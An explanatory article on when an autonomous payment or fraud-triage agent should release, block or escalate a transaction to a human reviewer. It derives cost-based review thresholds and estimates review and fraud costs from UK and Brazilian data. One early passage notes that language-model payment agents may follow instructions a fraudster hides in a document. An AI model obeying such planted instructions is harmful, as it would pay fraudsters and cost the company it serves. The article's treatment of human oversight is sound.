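# When an autonomous financial agent should pass a transaction to a human reviewer

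## The decision: release, block or ask a person

An autonomous financial agent is software that takes financial actions, such as sending a payment or closing a fraud alert, without a person approving each step. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, uses the term "agentic AI" for autonomous systems that plan, reason and carry out complex goals. Much of the software that handles payments is simpler, but whatever its design, it can release each payment, block it, or escalate it by passing the case to a human reviewer.

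Escalating every transaction saves no work, but an agent that never escalates will sometimes pay a thief or turn away an honest supplier when a clerk could have settled the matter with one phone call. An escalation rule has to fall between these extremes, and it needs a reason for sending one payment to the clerk and releasing another.

### Three kinds of agent

The simplest kind of agent is a fraud classifier in front of a payment system. It is a statistical model, trained on past honest and fraudulent payments, that scores how suspicious each new payment looks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works for online merchants. The model settles most of the thousands of purchases that come in every day. Fraud analysts have time to review only a small fraction, perhaps 5%, which should be the hardest cases.

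A language-model agent can read documents, call other programs and take a series of steps, so it can compare an invoice with the purchase order and then pay it, or shop on someone's behalf. By mid-2025 the US bank BNY had an agent that validates payment instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. Such agents create risks beyond fraud by outsiders. They may pay an invoice twice, exceed a spending limit or follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a document.

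Other agents triage money-laundering alerts. A bank's monitoring software raises an alert when a transaction resembles laundering. The agent closes alerts that have an innocent explanation and passes the rest to an investigator. Here, "release" means closing the alert. The cost of wrongly closing an alert is harder to estimate than the cost of a stolen payment, and it may come much later, as a regulator's fine.

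### How far firms use them

Agentic AI has spread quickly in finance, according to firms' own reports. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 628 organisations, including 203 fintechs and 149 traditional financial institutions. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026 (Digital Today, 2026). Among the financial firms, 52% reported active adoption of agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% scaling it up or transforming their business with it. Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). In fraud detection, 57% of firms used AI of some kind, at least as a pilot.

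These figures do not show how many firms let software move money without approval. The share is presumably much smaller than 52%, because that figure covers firms whose agents answer customers' questions as well as firms whose agents pay suppliers. TechCentral (2026), carrying a Reuters report, lists customer service and back-office work among the main uses, alongside fraud detection.

US banks have been restricting customers' use of outside agents. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts, and Charles Schwab and Citigroup took the same position within days, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Schwab was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move client money. Morgan Stanley also blocks such agents,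 and Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money that leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Several of the banks still let outside tools read balances through approved connections.

Wells Fargo has no outright ban, but its terms since November 24 treat every transaction that a customer's agent starts as one the customer authorised. Citi, Citizens and PNC also rewrote their terms in November to make customers responsible for what their agents do, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. These measures are mainly precautionary, as Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. The banks' systems cannot distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer.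 Consumer law on unauthorised transfers may override the new terms, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*. If the terms hold, customers bear the losses from their agents' mistakes, and so have good reason to care about when an agent stops to ask a person.

### One invoice, from score to decision

An agent that pays a company's suppliers might receive a €2,000 invoice from a supplier the company has used for years, but with a new bank account on it. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice in the supplier's name with their own account number.

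The agent finds a matching purchase order and a delivery record, and looks up the supplier's payment history. A model turns all this into a score that is higher for more suspicious payments. Suppose this invoice's score corresponds to a 2% chance that the company should not make the payment, because of fraud or a mistake by the agent. This chance is the error probability, q.

Three costs matter, and the figures here are assumptions for the sake of the example:

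- If the agent releases a payment that it should have stopped, the company loses L = €2,000. L is net of whatever the company gets back, which in this case is nothing.
- If the agent blocks a payment that it should have made, the company loses B = €60 in late fees, phone calls and a supplier's goodwill.
- If the agent escalates, the review costs c = €6, for a few minutes of a clerk's time and the delay.

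The expected loss is €40 (2% of €2,000) from releasing the payment and €58.80 (98% of €60) from blocking it. Escalating costs €6 if we assume, generously, that the clerk is always right. So the agent should ask the clerk, even though 98 out of 100 such invoices are good and acting on the more likely answer would mean paying.

The best action changes when q is very low or very high. If the account were familiar and q were only 0.1%, releasing the payment would have an expected cost of €2, which is less than the €6 cost of a review. If q were 95%, blocking would also be cheaper than a review, with an expected cost of €3, because only 5% of such payments are good. Escalation becomes the cheapest choice somewhere between 0.1% and 2%, and stops being the cheapest somewhere between 2% and 95%. A value of q at which the best action changes is called a threshold, and the range between the lower and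 upper thresholds is the review band.

Payments firms already use rougher versions of this. The executives' accounts in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* (October 2026) suggest that payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information help determine when a person steps in. The new bank account would count as unfamiliar activity. However, such signals don't establish how unfamiliar a €2,000 payment has to be to justify a €6 review.

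### The terms

In fraud detection, a "positive" is a payment that the model flags as bad. A false positive is a good payment that the agent blocks, which costs B, and a false negative is a bad payment that it releases, which costs L. In the example, a false negative costs 33 times as much as a false positive.

Researchers call letting a model decline the cases it is unsure of selective prediction, or the reject option. In this literature, a model "rejects" a case when it gives no answer. For a payment agent, that means escalating the payment rather than blocking it, because blocking is an answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system as a predictor, which gives the answers, and a rejector, which picks out the cases where the predictor is likely to be wrong.

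An agent may decline to decide a case because it is ambiguous or because it is novel. An invoice that lists a new bank account for a known supplier may be ambiguous, because honest and fraudulent invoices of this sort look alike in the data. More training data will not separate them if it doesn't show whether the supplier really changed banks. A case is novel when it is too unlike the training data for the model's answer to deserve much trust. For example, an agent trained only on invoices from European suppliers may give a confident score to one from a very different region. A rule based only on the score can miss this problem, because the score comes from the same model that was not trained on such cases.

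Coverage is the share of cases that the agent settles without a reviewer. Write g(x) = 1 if the agent settles case x and g(x) = 0 if it escalates; coverage is then the average of g(x) over all cases. The selective risk is the average loss on the settled cases alone:

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among the cases the agent decides itself. For example, if an agent escalates 500 of 10,000 invoices and settles the other 9,500, its coverage is 95%. If it gets 19 of those 9,500 wrong, its selective risk is 0.2%.

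As the agent escalates more of its doubtful cases, its coverage (the share of cases it decides itself) falls. If its scores are any good, its error rate on those cases falls too. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this risk-coverage trade-off in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it had to label every picture. They then set a ceiling on the error rate and let the method decline as many pictures as necessary to stay below it. With a ceiling of 5%, the network still labelled 96% of the test pictures. Coverage fell to 85% with a ceiling of 2%, and to 79% with a ceiling of 1%. The method is guaranteed to keep the error rate below the ceiling with a probability of 99.9%, provided that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Payments meet that condition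 less readily than photographs do, since fraudsters change their methods.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) defines two ways to choose a point on this curve. The user can cap the error rate and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest error rate. A company with two clerks and 10,000 invoices has to use the second, because the clerks can review only some of the invoices. If either method only counts errors, it ignores how much money each error loses. The 19 mistakes above cost €1,140 if they are all wrong blocks and €38,000 if they are all wrong releases.

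Learning to defer extends selective prediction by also considering how good the reviewer is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced the term, gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma and is poor at spotting a type without pigment. Ordinary selective prediction would send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them than the model, the model should answer even though it is unsure. Similarly, the agent should not send the invoice with the new bank account to a clerk who approves anything with a familiar supplier's name on it, because the review would cost €6 and catch nothing.

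A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 2% of the payments it scores at 2% are bad. An uncalibrated model can still be useful if it ranks payments correctly. A correct ranking is enough for an agent to escalate the 500 most doubtful invoices, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's method also needs only a ranking. Weighing costs, however, requires calibrated probabilities. If a stated 2% were really 0.2%, the expected loss from releasing the €2,000 invoice would be €4 instead of €40, and the €6 review would cost more than the expected loss.

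### Where the idea comes from

The reject option began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used statistical decision theory to handle worn or smudged characters. The method weights each outcome, including rejection, by its consequences and chooses the system with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for rejecting and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. Both papers took the underlying probabilities as known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied what is possible when a system has to learn from a limited sample, and named the risk-coverage trade-off. They showed that even where a perfect classifier exists, a system that must guarantee no errors may, in bad cases, have to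 decline every input. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks, and Madras and colleagues extended it to include the reviewer who receives the declined cases.

Chow's approach starts by assigning a cost to each outcome. Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred to set a target error rate because in many applications nobody can say what the costs are. Their example is the cost of an autopilot handing the car back to its driver. This objection is weaker for payments than for cars, because the amount is printed on the invoice and a company can time its clerks and add up its late fees. Poor calibration is a separate problem, since *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors.

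## Deriving the threshold from costs

In the invoice example, the agent asked a clerk because a €6 review was cheaper than the expected loss from either paying (€40) or refusing (€58.80). Making the same comparison at every error probability gives the full rule. The derivation assumes for now that a clerk is always available and always right, and that the company knows L, B and c.

### Two thresholds from three costs

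For a payment with error probability q, the three actions have these expected costs:

- release: qL
- block: (1 − q)B
- escalate: c

As q rises, releasing becomes more expensive and blocking becomes cheaper, while the cost of a review stays the same. A review is cheaper than releasing when c < qL, or q > c/L. It is cheaper than blocking when c < (1 − q)B, or q < 1 − c/B. So the agent should escalate when

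c/L < q < 1 − c/B

and should release below this band and block above it. With L = €2,000, B = €60 and c = €6, the band runs from 0.3% to 90%. It starts so low because a wrong release is expensive: a 0.3% chance of losing €2,000 is already worth €6.

If reviews cost too much, the band disappears. An agent with no reviewer would release the payment while qL is less than (1 − q)B and block it after that, so it would switch at q = B/(L + B), which is 2.9% here. At that point either action has an expected cost of LB/(L + B), or €58.25. An agent that always picks the cheaper action never faces a higher expected cost than this, so a review of this payment can't save more. If c is higher than LB/(L + B), the agent should never escalate. For example, if reviews cost €70, the agent should release this payment when q is below 2.9% and block it otherwise.

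L is how much worse it is to release a bad payment than to block it, and B is how much worse it is to block a good payment than to release it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the two-action threshold from all four outcomes and warns against measuring them from different starting points. One example is a German loan dataset whose cost table assigns 5 to lending to a defaulter and 1 to turning away a good customer. The 5 is lost cash and the 1 is a profit that the bank never made, so the table's totals do not match the change in the bank's assets. This mistake does not change the threshold. The bank should refuse a loan when the chance of default exceeds 1/(1 + 5), about 17%, whether it books the 1 as a cost of refusing or as a gain from lending. But a company that wants to add up what its agent costs per year needs to measure every outcome from the same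 baseline.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule covers the simpler case in which a system either gives its most likely answer or declines, and every wrong answer has the same cost, w. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is w(1 − p). The system should decline when this exceeds the cost of declining, c, which happens when p < 1 − c/w.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule for any set of losses. The classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, and declines if that loss is higher than the cost of declining. For a payment, the lowest expected loss is the smaller of qL and (1 − q)B, and it is higher than c exactly when q lies inside the review band. If L and B both equal w, the band runs from c/w to 1 − c/w, which is Chow's rule again. This band closes when c reaches w/2, because the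 expected loss from deciding without a review is never more than w/2.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (*Act or Escalate?*, 2026) apply the single-cost version to language-model agents. If a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% sure. They prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if the agent's probabilities are accurate. They also prove that a constant bias in those probabilities raises the expected cost.

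A single error cost, w, does not suit payments, because wrongly releasing a payment costs far more than wrongly blocking one. With w = €60, the agent would act whenever it was 90% sure. It would then pay the invoice with the new bank account, which it is 98% sure is legitimate, and take on an expected loss of €40 to save €6 on review. With w = €2,000, it would need to be 99.7% sure. It would then send the clerk a payment that was 95% likely to be bad, spending €6 on review when refusing has an expected cost of €3. The agent should require 99.7% confidence to pay and 90% confidence to refuse.

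All of this depends on q being accurate. Mao (2025) recounts in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that a cutoff on a model's confidence is generally not the best rule unless the model is already the best possible classifier. They instead train a separate hand-over rule alongside the model. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposes a smaller change, which is to keep the cutoffs but set a different one for each class. The review band already has two cutoffs, so a company that distrusts its probabilities can adjust each one using past payments.

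### Why the threshold depends on the amount

For a €50 payment with the same B and c, the review band starts at 12% instead of 0.3%. The table shows how the band changes with payment size, assuming the company would lose the full amount.

| Payment (L) | Release below | Block above | Most a review can save, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 12% | 90% | €27.27 |
| €200 | 3% | 90% | €46.15 |
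| €2,000 | 0.3% | 90% | €58.25 |
| €20,000 | 0.03% | 90% | €59.82 |

Below €6.67 there is no band, and the agent should settle every payment itself.

A single confidence cutoff for all payments therefore wastes money, even if the company chooses the best one. Suppose the agent has 500 invoices for €50 and 500 for €2,000, all with an error probability q of 2%. The expected cost of releasing an invoice is €1 for the small ones and €40 for the large ones, while escalating any invoice costs €6. The agent should release the small ones and escalate the large ones, for a total expected cost of €3,500. But a single cutoff has to treat all 1,000 invoices alike because they have the same q. Releasing them all has an expected cost of €20,500, and escalating them all costs €6,000.

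*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a separate threshold for each transaction. In their model, flagging a transaction costs a fixed sum for investigating it and contacting the cardholder, whether or not it is fraud. Missing a fraud costs the amount of the transaction. The threshold is the fixed sum divided by the amount, or c/L, the lower end of the review band. If handling a flagged transaction costs €10, a €1,000 transaction needs attention once its fraud probability passes 1%. At 10%, letting it through has an expected cost of €100.

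The same paper tests whether it also helps to train the model to minimize money lost instead of to maximize statistical fit. On 31,763 transactions from a large bank, a logistic regression trained this way saved the most money of the four models compared, although it had the lowest F1 score, a common measure of accuracy on the rare class. All four models used the amount-dependent threshold, so the experiment does not measure how much the threshold saves.

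The paper also uses a dataset of European card transactions, which shows a weakness in using the amount as the loss. About a third of the frauds were for less than €1.10, too little to justify a €6 review on amount alone. But thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny purchase before making a large one, and in such cases L should include the later purchases that a review would prevent. Elkan's card example allows for this by crediting the bank with $20 for each fraud it refuses, because a refusal may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest.

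B can also grow with the amount. In Elkan's example, refusing an honest purchase costs $20 for annoying the customer, plus the 2% of the purchase the bank would have earned. That comes to $60 on a $2,000 purchase and $420 on a $20,000 purchase. If a review costs $6, the upper threshold is 90% for the smaller purchase and 98.6% for the larger, so the software should refuse the larger purchase without review only when fraud is nearly certain.

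Thresholds that vary by payment also affect how to build the model. A common way to make a classifier take costs into account is to change the mix of its training data, for instance by discarding most of the honest payments so that it predicts fraud more readily. Elkan shows that moving a classifier's cutoff from 50% to t requires multiplying the number of honest examples by t/(1 − t). This means keeping about 3 in every 1,000 honest examples for a €2,000 payment and about 136 for a €50 payment, so the company would need a new model for every amount. Elkan instead recommends training one model on the unaltered data and computing each decision from the model's probabilities and the costs.

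A company whose probabilities are poorly calibrated can instead search past data for the cutoff that minimises total cost. The scikit-learn tutorial *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* demonstrates this search, and includes a card-fraud example in which the cost depends on each transaction's amount. The method is a compromise because a single cutoff treats the €50 invoices the same as the €2,000 ones, but a company could run the search separately for small, medium and large payments.

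### Setting an error rate instead

The main alternative is to cap the error rate and maximise coverage, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do. Their method sorts a sample of cases with known answers by the model's confidence and searches for a cutoff. At each step, it counts the errors above the cutoff and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If this upper bound is below the target, the method lowers the cutoff to let in more cases; otherwise it raises it. With 5,000 cases the search takes 13 steps, and each bound is made slightly stricter to allow for the number of cutoffs tried. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% while the model still answered almost 60% of the test cases. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five.

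Such guarantees need a lot of data when the target error rate is low. To show with 99.9% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 0.2%, even at a single cutoff chosen in advance, a company would need about 3,450 checked payments with no mistakes.

An overall error rate can also hide the mistakes that matter most. The agent in the previous section settled 9,500 invoices and got 19 wrong, an error rate of 0.2%. If only 25 of those invoices were bad and all 19 mistakes were wrong releases, the agent paid 76% of the bad invoices it decided itself.

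The Neyman-Pearson criterion avoids this by limiting one error rate and minimising the other. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021), which uses card fraud as an example, describes the limit as usually small, such as 5%. A payments firm could limit the share of honest payments it blocks and then catch as much fraud as possible, or limit the share of fraud it misses and then block as few honest payments as possible.

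An agent that has to decide every case may be unable to limit both error rates at once. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, let the system leave some cases undecided. They limit the error rate for each class, counting only decided cases, and minimise the share left undecided. The best rule again has two thresholds with an undecided range between them, like the review band, but the thresholds come from the two limits instead of from L, B and c. In a test on reoffending data with a limit of 25%, a standard method that had to classify everyone kept one error rate below the limit, but the other was well above it. Rava and Gang's method typically kept both error rates below the limit.

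Their guarantee holds however poor the model's scores are, and even if the proportion of fraud changes, but not if fraudulent payments start to look different. The method also needs a safety margin. In simulations in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026), classifiers tuned without a margin to detect exactly 95% of the cases in a sample detected less than 95% of new cases on average, because the tuning had partly fitted the quirks of the sample.

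### The price implied by an error rate

Setting a target error rate or coverage implicitly puts a price on mistakes. Franc and colleagues prove that three goals lead to the same kind of rule: minimising total cost, maximising coverage under a limit on the error rate, and minimising the error rate at a required coverage. The system should settle the cases whose expected loss is below a cutoff and decline the rest, with only the value of the cutoff depending on the goal.

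Suppose an agent keeps its average error rate at 0.2% by settling payments itself when its chance of being wrong is below 1% and sending the rest to a reviewer at €6 each. This threshold makes sense only if a mistake costs €600, since a 1% chance of losing €600 equals the €6 review fee. The agent therefore treats wrong blocks and wrong releases as equally costly, whether the payment is €50 or €20,000. The implied cost is calculated from the 1% threshold rather than the 0.2% average because the average includes many payments with almost no risk.

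The Neyman-Pearson criterion also implies a penalty for each error. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, replace the limit on an error rate with a penalty for each error of that kind, and search for the penalty at which the limit is just met. For any given penalty, the problem is ordinary cost minimisation. Under fairly general conditions, the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one. If no penalty is high enough, the limit cannot be met.

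Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, work out such a price for fraudulent applications to open bank accounts. They wanted to catch as much fraud as possible while rejecting no more than 5% of honest applicants, which for their model meant a cutoff at a fraud probability of 5.1%. An agent that chooses only between accepting and rejecting should switch at B/(L + B), so a cutoff of t implies L/B = (1 − t)/t. By this reckoning, a missed fraud costs roughly 18 times as much as a false alarm. Alves and colleagues point out that a different model with the same 5% limit would have a different cutoff and so imply a different ratio, even though the cost of fraud had not changed. They therefore repeated their experiments with the ratio five times higher and five times lower.

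### Choosing between costs and rates

For supplier payments, costs are a better starting point than a fixed limit on false alarms, because the amounts vary widely and the company knows them. If the model gets worse at telling good payments from bad but its probabilities stay calibrated, a cost-based rule sends more payments to a clerk, because more of them fall inside the review band. Under a fixed limit, a worse model misses more fraud.

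Limiting an error rate is more useful when nobody can put a credible price on the harm. Huang's example is medical screening, where mistakes cause anxiety and pain. In finance, the closest case is an agent that closes money-laundering alerts. A rate limit also makes sense when a contract or regulator already sets one, or when the model ranks cases well but its probabilities are unreliable. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) treats minimising weighted costs and limiting an error rate as separate approaches. Only the second lets a firm directly control how often a particular error happens.

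A company can use each method to check the other. If it sets a rate, it can calculate the implied price of a mistake and ask whether its finance department would accept that figure. If it sets costs, it can calculate how many honest suppliers the agent will block each month. If that number is unacceptable, B was probably too low.

### Rare, very large losses

Minimising expected cost treats a certain loss of €6 as equal to a 0.3% chance of losing €2,000. This is reasonable for a company that makes thousands of such payments. If it released 10,000 of them, each with that chance of loss, and the errors were independent, it would expect to lose €60,000, with a standard deviation of about €11,000, which is predictable enough to budget for.

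Suppose that checking a single €2 million payment properly costs €400, because it takes a second signature and several phone calls. The lower threshold is then €400/€2,000,000, or 0.02%. If q is 0.01%, the expected loss is €200, so the rule releases the payment. But a company that could not survive losing €2 million would gladly pay €400 to remove that risk.

Economists describe this attitude with a utility function, which counts a large loss as more than proportionally worse than a small one. A common choice, exponential utility, has a single parameter T, the company's risk tolerance. T is roughly the largest sum for which the company would accept an even bet of winning T or losing T/2. The agent should then prefer a review to releasing when

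q > (e^(c/T) − 1) / (e^(L/T) − 1)

When L is small compared with T, this is almost the same as c/L. With T = €500,000, the threshold for the €2,000 invoice is still 0.3%. For the €2 million payment, the threshold falls from 0.02% to about 0.0015%, so a payment with a q of 0.01% now goes to review. The company would pay up to about €2,700 to avoid that risk, although the expected loss is €200.

Many firms also limit risk by requiring that losses stay below a set amount with a probability of, say, 99.9%. This test alone would pass the €2 million payment, because the 0.01% chance of disaster falls within the 0.1% of outcomes that the test doesn't cover. A limit on the average loss in the worst 0.1% of outcomes would catch it, since that average is €200,000.

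Small payments can also add up to one large loss if they go wrong together. Suppose 200 invoices of €2,000 each name the same new bank account, and there is a 0.2% chance that the account belongs to a fraudster. Each invoice alone has an expected loss of €4, and its 0.2% risk is below the 0.3% threshold, so the agent pays them all. But the company then has a 0.2% chance of losing €400,000, and one €6 phone call about the account would have settled all 200 cases. The call is worth making even if the company is not risk-averse, because the expected loss on the group is €800. The agent should have applied the threshold to the account instead of to each invoice.

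For the largest payments, the thresholds become too small to use. With a €6 review, the threshold for a €2 million payment is 3 in a million even without risk aversion. To show with 95% confidence that the true error probability is below that, a company would need about a million similar payments with no bad ones. No company has such a record for its largest payments, so companies have good reason to send every payment above a certain size to a person, whatever its score.

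## Estimating what errors and escalations cost

To use the review band, a company needs values for c, L and B, the extra costs of one more review, one more wrong release and one more wrong block. The invoice shows the amount, but the company has to estimate the cost of a clerk's time, the share of a stolen payment it could recover, and the damage from refusing an honest supplier. These costs exclude office rent, which stays the same whatever the agent does with the payment.

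### The review cost

Staff time is usually the largest part of c, but public data on it is scarce. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib et al., 2026), a simulation of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix, had no public source for how long an analyst spends on an alert, so it assumes a median of six minutes. It also assumes that some cases take much longer, which puts the mean at about 7.2 minutes. A company should use the mean, because it pays for the long cases too.

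The wage should be "loaded", meaning it includes the employer's taxes, pension contributions and paid holidays. It also has to cover the paid hours when the clerk is not reviewing. If a clerk costs €27 per paid hour and reviews payments for six hours of an eight-hour day, an hour of reviewing costs €36, or 60 cents a minute. A review of 7.2 minutes then costs about €4.30. If one review in 20 makes a payment late, and a late payment costs €34, delay adds an average of €1.70 per review. The total is the €6 used in the running example.

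Delay can cost a bank more directly. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to three extra business days. They are liable for any interest or charges that the delay causes the payer, according to a government statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2024). The government could not reliably estimate what holding payments costs firms. The Regulatory Policy Committee accepted in its official review of the government's estimates, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), that asking the industry for more data would probably not help.

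Even the number of alerts is uncertain. The government estimated that 2.7 to 16.4 million payments, or 0.04% to 0.24% of the total, raise a potential fraud alert. Its first estimate, which contained a spreadsheet error, was 16 to 27 million. The range came from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, which does not collect data on the scam payments that banks prevent.

For online shops, c also includes sales lost when customers give up during a check. One payment provider began asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a merchant directly from their bank account. The share of payments completed then fell by about 10 percentage points, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. If the merchant earns €20 on a sale, losing one more sale in ten adds €2 to the cost of each check. The real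 cost may be lower, because some of those customers may have paid by card instead and a few may have been thieves. The 10-point figure comes from a single stakeholder's before-and-after comparison.

### Average and marginal cost

Dividing a review team's budget by the number of reviews gives the average cost, which can be far above the cost of one more review. Suppose a supervisor and case-management software cost €60,000 a year, and the team does 10,000 reviews at €6 each. The average cost is €12, but sending one more invoice to the team still costs €6. The average matters when the company decides whether to have a review team. The company should use €6 to set the threshold, unless the new threshold would create enough work to require another supervisor or a bigger software licence.

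McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* gives an example in which an agent's marginal cost is lower than its average cost. Using a conversational agent to sign up 2,500 new customers a year cost $10,000 to $15,000, or $4 to $6 per customer. Doubling the number of customers raised the total to $15,000 to $20,000, so each additional customer cost about $2.

McKinsey also estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an agent that handles customer service for a bank. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, account for 20 to 25%. McKinsey gives no sample or method for these figures. To calculate the cost of one review from them, a company also needs to know what share of cases people review. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of cases when a bank's agent signs up customers. If the same range applied to customer service, one review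 would cost 3.5 to 7.5 times the average variable cost of a case.

### The loss from a wrong release

If the company bears the loss itself, L is roughly

L = A(1 − r) + h

where A is the amount, r is the share the company gets back from any source, and h is the extra cost of dealing with the mistake, such as investigating it, correcting the accounts and paying any penalty.

Brazil publishes unusually detailed data on r, the share of a fraud loss that is recovered. Victims of fraud on Pix can ask their bank to start a recovery process, in which the receiving bank freezes whatever is left in the fraudster's account and returns it after an investigation. In 2025 this process returned 8.96% of the value of the claims that banks accepted, according to Zeimarani and colleagues' analysis of central bank data. Another 52.3% stayed lost because the account was empty, and 29.8% was still missing after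 a partial refund. In one case from the central bank's training material, the money left the first accounts two to four minutes after it arrived.

At that recovery rate, the company would lose €1,821 of a stolen €2,000. Adding €179 for investigation and paperwork brings L back to €2,000. The 8.96% rate excludes claims that banks rejected, frauds that nobody reported, and money that receiving banks froze on their own suspicion, which the central bank counts separately. The rate can also change quickly. It rose to 14.2% in February to April 2026, after new rules began to take effect, but the accepted claims had also become fewer and larger, so the rules may not explain the whole increase.

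The recovery rate also depends on the kind of mistake. If the agent pays a genuine invoice twice, the supplier will probably return the money or deduct it from the next bill, so L might be only €30 of staff time. Suppose an invoice has a 1.5% chance of being a duplicate and a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent, for a total error probability of 2%. The expected loss from releasing it is €10.45, compared with €40 if the fraud L of €2,000 applied to both risks. An agent that estimates the two risks separately can give each its own L.

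### Reimbursement in the UK

Reimbursement rules can move most of the loss from the payer to the banks. The UK has the most extensive data on this, covering authorised push-payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending money. Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse victims up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, and the sending firm can deduct an excess of up to £100 unless the customer's vulnerability contributed to the fraud. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning.

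The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money they lost, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. The average loss works out at about £1,200 across 301,500 eligible claims.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* gives two other reimbursement rates, 97% for claims covered by the policy and 65% for all claims. The 88% figure includes some money that the rules do not require firms to repay, such as losses above the cap. None of these rates is right for a sending bank's own L, because the receiving bank pays half of each reimbursement. On a £2,000 scam with no excess, the sending bank loses £1,000 plus its handling costs.

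The company in the running example would probably get nothing, because the rules cover only individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. They exclude international payments and disputes over the quality of goods. They also define a scam as deceiving a consumer, so it is unclear how they apply when a fraudster deceives the consumer's software agent instead.

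These rules may change. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. A separate UK Treasury consultation, which closed on October 6, asked how liability rules should adapt to payments by AI agents, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026).

### Why a cost-of-fraud multiple is a poor value for L

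Companies that sell fraud-prevention software often publish a multiple for the full cost of fraud, such as €4 for every €1 stolen. They benefit from a high number, but even an accurate multiple can be wrong for L because it often includes review teams, software and sales lost to false alarms. Review time is already counted in c and false alarms in B, while most software costs the same whether or not one more fraud gets through. If the company used this multiple to set L at €8,000 for its €2,000 invoice, the lower threshold would fall from 0.3% to 0.075%, and the company would pay €6 for a clerk to review invoices with an expected loss of €2.

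Frontier Economics estimates that the UK's new policies on push-payment fraud cost payment firms £44 million to £56 million a year on top of reimbursement, or £220 to £280 for each of about 200,000 eligible claims a year. A bank would not save that much by stopping one more scam, because the largest part of the money went on detecting and preventing fraud. The total is also rough, because Frontier scaled it up from the answers of 17 firms. Where a firm could not say how much of a cost was due to the policies, Frontier assumed 50% in one scenario and 80% in the other.

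If a regulator would fine the company for having poor controls, L should likewise include only the increase in the expected fine from one more wrong release. That increase is close to zero for most single payments, but it may be the largest part of L for an agent that closes money-laundering alerts.

### The cost of a wrong block

B includes the cost of sorting out the refusal, the profit lost if the payment never goes through (the margin on the sale, not its price), and the expected cost of the other party leaving. For the €2,000 invoice, the €60 might consist of €15 for phone calls, a €20 late fee, and a 1% chance of losing a supplier discount worth €2,500. That 1% is the hardest part to estimate. If the chance is 3%, B is €110 and the upper threshold rises from 90% to about 94.5%.

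Published values for B are often guesses. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that wrongly blocking a payment costs R$50 plus 2% of its amount. Their formula resembles the one in Elkan's card example, but neither is based on measurements. Frontier Economics asked UK payment firms about friction, but the firms supplied no comparable data on how often they hold payments, how many of those payments are honest, or how long the delays last.

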